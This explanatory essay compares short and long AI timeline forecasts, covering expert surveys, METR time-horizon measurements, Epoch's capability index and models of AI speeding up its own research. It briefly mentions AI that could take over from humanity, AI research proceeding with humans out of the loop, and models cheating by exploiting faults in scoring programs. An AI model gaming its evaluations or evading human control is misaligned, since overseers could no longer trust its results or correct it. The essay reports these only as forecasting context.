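# Short and long AI timelines, and whether the planning fallacy explains the difference

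## What is being forecast, and how far apart are the forecasts?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide how soon to prepare for very capable AI, but the forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026, one group of specialist forecasters expected AI to take over the work of AI research during 2027. Half a year earlier, the typical member of a standing panel of experts expected AI to start outperforming most professionals around 2050.

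Some people with long AI timelines suspect that those with short timelines are committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that similar projects ran late. Whether they are right depends partly on what each side is predicting, because forecasters choose different milestones and state their dates in different ways.

### Milestones

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests some concrete thresholds in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on planning under uncertainty: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims turned out wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual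 work, though the exact definition varies between surveys. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from below but whose edge is hard to find up close. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but he calls this debatable.

The wording of a question alone can shift the forecast date by decades. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would surpass people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that the respondents' combined forecast, assuming science continued undisrupted, was a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of every occupation, the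 forecast did not reach 50% until 2116, according to the first version of the study (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

But an occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The 69-year gap between the two answers can therefore hardly reflect a settled belief about technology. Perhaps respondents picture a test problem when they read "task" and a whole career, with clients and responsibilities, when they read "occupation".

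Both questions concern what will be feasible, which is separate from when it will be adopted. A bank may need years to reorganise itself around a system that could already do its work, and the law may require a human signature for even longer. In the newsletter post *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including a system with particular abilities, an impact in the physical world, AI running AI research with humans out of the loop, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone could consistently expect the first of these in three years and a visible effect on the physical economy in twenty, and either camp could cite them in support.

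Forecasters who think AI will speed up its own development tend to use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the project's term for something close to a strong AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

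Forecasts also differ in their conditions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. If governments ordered a halt, those forecasts would no longer apply, whereas an unconditional forecast of a particular year would be wrong.

### What a median leaves out

A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the coming years and leaves some for "never". The median of this probability distribution is the year by which the running total reaches 50%. In forecasts of advanced AI, the probability usually rises fast to a peak and then declines over decades, so the median is well after the most likely year.

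Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for short timelines who now works at the AI Futures Project, published a curve of this kind for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Forethought, the curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. The middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, so he left at least a 10% chance that such AI would not exist by 2050. Ord's curve, for transformative AI, is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

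Ord thinks a substantial part of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. People who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, which would matter enormously. More conservative people answer that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's own distribution. For survey results, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of only the median. It pools the questions on tasks and occupations and estimates a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

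### Three forecasters and one question

Different definitions do not explain all of the difference between forecasts, as a three-hour written conversation from 2023 shows. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, invited three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject: Kokotajlo, then still at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. To keep them on the same subject, Habryka asked all three the same question: when would AI be capable of taking over 99% of the jobs that people were doing entirely remotely in 2023? The question excludes robotics, since remote work needs no body, and it concerns ability, so slow adoption cannot account for a late answer.

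In *AI Timelines*, Habryka reports that Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, which counted from 2023 gives 2027, 2036 and 2063. A second question, meant to test physical effects, was when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as now. Habryka conceded that both questions were far from perfect measures, but expected them to bring out most of the differences.

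Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same model. They estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI and when developers would have that much, and they counted better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. They differed over the inputs. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power required was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, and he expected less trouble turning a promising system into a working one.

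Erdil disagreed for a different reason. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years later, he would judge that this kind of model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he said, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra about remote jobs. But if the model was wrong in important ways, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he expected the long wait typical of technologies that nobody yet has a concrete plan to build. His 40-year estimate therefore combines a date near Cotra's with much later ones.

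Erdil also thought Kokotajlo had made very little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the saying that things take longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo answered that the law doesn't apply when extrapolating a measured trend. Their exchange is an example of the planning-fallacy dispute between two people who had already agreed on the milestone.

### Opinion in 2026

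The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under the institute's strict definition, AGI is a commercially available system that, in each mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

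The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and moves their unconditional median to the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the 80% and the dates are separate medians over many people.

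The panel's surveys ask experts to predict what other panelists will conclude, which has already caused one misreading. In an early wave, the institute published 23% as though it were the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute restated the finding after a critic objected: the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match.

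A strict AGI threshold may also make the experts look more conservative about AI's effects than they are. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank as at least a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture. That is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so some of them seem to expect enormous change from systems that wouldn't meet the institute's definition of AGI.

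The AI Futures Project's forecasts are at the other end of the range. According to its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 by April 2025, then to December 2030 by January 2026, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. In April 2026 both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

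Then METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They based this on several extrapolations and a model of AI-assisted research. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. The group's probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

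Outside the project, reactions to METR's estimate varied. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. By 19 November the defence press was covering the story, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

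Other researchers had already moved somewhat in the same direction. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research estimates a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, about double an earlier estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats full automation within a few years as a serious possibility, but not as its central forecast.

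Heads of AI companies have been making similar forecasts for longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. In May 2026 his colleague Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his forecast as evidence for acceleration. In a summary of LEAP's early findings, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) says industry leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

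| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Sandkühler and colleagues) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, strictly defined | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, strictly defined | 50% by 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
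| Toby Ord, 2026 (Forethought) | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) | AI able to build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

A minority of published AI researchers and LEAP panelists hold the five-year view. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, at least half the experts on the panel expect it in 2050 or later. The five-year view is normal among company leaders and at the AI Futures Project. Independent writers and safety researchers are divided, and Ord gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance within five years.

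None of these groups is an ideal source. Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also raise money on expectations of what those models will become. The AI Futures Project is a handful of people who chose the subject because they think it is urgent. The survey of researchers is broad, but it is three years old and its answers vary widely with the wording of the questions. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in a later round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that these researchers' median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, and that AI seems to have done so in September 2026.

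Definitions also can't fully explain the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. Top-Expert-Dominating AI demands more skill than LEAP's AGI does, yet forecasters at the AI Futures Project give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts give LEAP's AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the gap comes from LEAP's cost ceiling and the wait for a majority of its panelists to agree, the project's no-slowdown condition, and the six eventful months between the two sets of answers. Even after accounting for these differences, a large disagreement about the pace of progress remains.

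### How "long" came to mean fewer years

A short timeline now means a median forecast of about five years or less, and a long one means a median of well over ten. According to an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, which Forethought summarises, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and argued for starting to prepare. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Many of today's sceptics expect it in 10 or 20 years, which would have counted as a short timeline before 2022.

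Forecasts have shortened, as Toner says. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 did. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and update forecasts, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year span. Erdil, who argued for long timelines in 2023, has since moved his median forecast for the full automation of remote work from the 2060s to 2045. That was about 20 years away when he gave it, which would have counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT.

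## Which trends point to transformative AI within five years?

People with short timelines mostly argue from measured trends. Developers train their largest models with more computing power each year, and researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Scores on tests of ability have risen along with both. If these trends continue at their recent pace, and transformative AI is only a few years of such progress away, it will arrive within about five years. Measurements support the claims about inputs and test scores fairly well. Most of the dispute is about how much more progress transformative AI requires, which is much harder to measure.

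### Computing power, algorithms and test scores

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as depending on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much computing power each year to reach the same capability. If a company also quadrupled the computing power used to train its largest model, its effective compute would grow 24-fold in a year. Without new chips, it would still grow sixfold, at least for a while. But researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage of computing power would probably slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in training compute.

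Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. According to Globaia, a site that charts the data, the scale is linear but arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

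The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 12 points apart. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, that same month. Models that don't reason this way improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found a smaller acceleration in METR's measurements in October 2024. It noted that both roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

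Epoch's trend line, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, gives a score of about 168 when extended to mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, and a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Both scores are at the top of the range, which suggests that progress has sped up again. But rescaling may explain part of the gap between these scores and the trend. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and the score of the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 in the newsletter.

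At 14 points a year, the best model would gain another 70 points in five years. But no score on the index corresponds to the level of a competent professional, so the index can show that progress is fast but not how far models are from that level.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task, has a more obvious human meaning. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

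METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks and tests AI models on them. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. METR then gives the AI model the tools it needs and runs the model six times on every task. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

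METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which (t / h)^b equals one quarter.

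A comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. On the curve through those two points, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that the horizon depends heavily on the reliability a job demands.

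A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

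### The measurements so far

In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated many of its results. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
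| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks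 that take a person about a working week.

The doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. By October 2026, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update, or a tenfold increase every year.

These rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling assumptions that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling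 time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

### A worked extrapolation

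In May 2026, Mythos Preview could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take humans 3.1 hours. Reaching a month of human work, about 167 hours, at the same success rate would require a 54-fold increase, or 5.75 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 23 months, until April 2028.

The arithmetic is simple, but it contains many assumptions:

- The 3.1-hour figure is accurate.
- The horizon keeps doubling every four months. That rules out a government halt, a shortage of chips and any further acceleration from AI doing AI research.
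- Month-long tasks are harder than three-hour tasks only in the way that three-hour tasks are harder than ten-minute ones.
- Success four times out of five is good enough.
- A month is long enough to stand for the work that matters.
- Skill at software, machine learning and cybersecurity carries over to other work.
- Companies and governments put the ability to use soon after it exists, since an unused system transforms nothing.

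To show which inputs matter most, the next table repeats the calculation with METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, and with two longer targets that forecasters at the AI Futures Project have used.

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Three working years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | October 2027 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
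| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 | January 2030 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | June 2029 | May 2031 | March 2032 |

Eight of the nine dates are within five years of December 2026, and the ninth is a few months later. An error in the starting point matters even less. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter, each date in the middle row would be only five months later. Anyone who accepts the other assumptions should therefore expect AI to be able to do month-long and probably year-long software tasks by the early 2030s. To reject a short timeline, a critic has to argue that the tasks are unrepresentative, that AI with such horizons would still not be transformative, or that growth in the horizon will slow.

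### Do coding tasks represent other work?

METR says its tasks don't represent most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge, and results that are hard to grade. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR also found that AI performed worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

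The usual reply is that AI being less capable in other fields doesn't stop the trend. When METR measured other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even a large gap in ability means a fairly short delay if the lagging field improves at the same rate. A field where AI's horizon is a hundred times shorter than in coding would be 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

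Recent AI gains may not extend to work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can verify the answer, and it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the shortfall didn't surprise him.

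The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest claim of this sort in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models on 1 September, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, while his central estimate for real work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference.

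Naam lists three objections that he received. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he converts into time horizons, may not be the right measure. This objection has some force, because doubling METR's own May figure of 3.1 hours once, for the four months to September, gives about 6 hours rather than 26.7. Much of the larger gap therefore seems to come from his conversion. The second is that Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind, may be far ahead of both companies. The third is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no system could reach an 80% success rate.

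Even if the 33-fold gap is accurate, it is only five doublings, which take 20 months on the trend. Naam's claim about speed, if correct, would weaken the case for short timelines more. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If AI improves that slowly at real work, the dates in the table are much too early for anything outside the benchmark. But four months is short enough that the trend predicts only one doubling, and employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

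Epoch ran its own test with work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and its researchers graded the results by the standards they expect of people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November the two models at the top of the capabilities index still didn't meet the standard for an employee. In a smaller trial the previous February, AI had failed every task that Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement, but they suggest that models can lead on benchmarks and still be unable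 to replace an ordinary research employee.

### What horizon would replace a worker?

The one-month threshold in the extrapolation is a round number. Someone who can finish a month-long task alone may still be unable to do the job for a year, because long projects usually involve colleagues and changing goals. METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as a long one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, some occupations may contain few long tasks, and a horizon of a few days could be enough for them, while other jobs might need a horizon of years.

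The AI Futures Project's model originally used time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder, its milestone for software engineering, would arrive. In April 2026, the project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it a huge weakness of the method that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

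They responded by looking for other quantities to extrapolate. One is revenue, but they prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies write software because of AI. A simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, horizons, uplift and revenue all led to quite similar dates, which the three forecasters found somewhat encouraging.

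The agreement among the three methods is less reassuring than it would be among three independent measurements, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and the full model handles everything else the same way. The uplift estimate is also disputed. METR's experiments found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the simple model needs nearly nine doublings and gives a date of spring 2030.

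The three also disagreed. In August their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. They had the same data and model, so the trends alone evidently don't settle the date.

### The shape of the curve

METR compared how well three curves fitted its data on models released from early 2019 to March 2025. An exponential, on which every doubling takes the same time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date.

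Many forecasters with short timelines nevertheless expect growth to be faster than exponential. One argument is that AI is speeding up AI research. That belief underlies Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve in which each doubling came sooner than the last. When METR measured GPT-5 that August, a commenter on the thread started by tdo objected that the curve required an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes.

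The commenter was right about the date, since Mythos Preview's horizon was still 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. But that was more than seven times GPT-5's horizon nine months earlier, and the old seven-month doubling time would have predicted about an hour. So the scenario's curve was too steep, and the seven-month trend was too shallow by a wider margin. The shorter doubling times since 2024 fit the data better than either.

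The choice of curve matters more for distant targets. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a working month after 23 months and a working year after 37. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches them after 18 and 25 months. If each takes 10% more time, it reaches them after 29 and 57 months. Lifland and colleagues call disagreement about the curve another huge weakness of forecasting from horizons, because it can lead to vastly different dates.

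Others expect an S-curve, in which growth starts exponentially and then levels off. METR rejects such a fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This resemblance is a sound reason not to publish the fit, but it also means that past measurements can't rule out a ceiling.

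*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, makes a more specific argument for a slowdown. It argues that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024 partly because developers were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their computing power, they can scale it up only as fast as their total computing power grows, and horizon growth should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows no slowdown so far. The post still gives a median of three years to AGI, so expecting a slowdown is compatible with a short timeline.

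There is also some evidence against sudden jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning and ran much larger training runs. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, but there was no large jump.

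The statistician William Fithian also questions whether every doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of this range, so some of the growth since 2023 may overstate real progress.

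The easy stretch doesn't explain the most recent growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above it, at one hour, in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within a year, a doubling time of roughly 97 days. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about 144 days. The speed-up in coding is therefore probably real. But given Fithian's result, there could be another easy or hard stretch between week-long and month-long tasks, and nobody will know until METR has timed many more people on them.

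## How much could AI speed up its own development?

The shortest forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI, the improved AI does more of that research, and progress gets faster. Forecasts that extend a steady trend in time horizons don't require this loop, but a strong loop would bring all their dates forward. In November 2026 METR estimated how far AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic, and several forecasters shortened their timelines within days.

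### The condition for acceleration

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. Software efficiency is the amount of ability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. When it doubles, the same chips can do roughly twice as much AI research. But the AI finds the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Each doubling comes faster than the last only if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles software efficiency.

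Call the number of doublings it yields r. With S for software efficiency and I for the total research done so far, the model is:

S ∝ I^r, and dI/dt ∝ S

Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last, so if the first took four months, the next three would take 3.2, 2.5 and 2 months. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress continues but gradually slows.

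Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only intelligence explosion because it needs no new chips. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since a fixed stock of chips must have some best possible software. With r at 1.5, the formula would give infinitely many doublings within 20 months. Companies also have to train a new model before they benefit from most improvements, which takes time. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered its probability of very fast acceleration.

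### Experiments need chips

The model above leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. If a company gains a thousand AI researchers but no additional chips, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour is work by both people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. If compute stays the same, doubling labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, and ten times the labour makes it about 3.5 times as fast. With compute fixed, the loop accelerates only if r is above about 1.8, instead of 1. Better algorithms might let the same chips run more experiments, which would lower that threshold.

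The formula is much less certain for large changes. It implies that a millionfold increase in labour on fixed chips would make progress about 2,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe. If labour and compute are instead poor substitutes, the gain would level off long before that. The two assumptions give similar answers for small increases in labour, so it is hard to tell from past data which is right. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, would accelerate progress. They argue that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

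A company can partly overcome a shortage of chips by choosing its experiments better. Someone who learns as much from one experiment as a colleague does from two needs half the computing power. Researchers call this skill research taste, and forecasts of how much AI could speed up its own development depend heavily on how good AI is at it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

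METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers ability on well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

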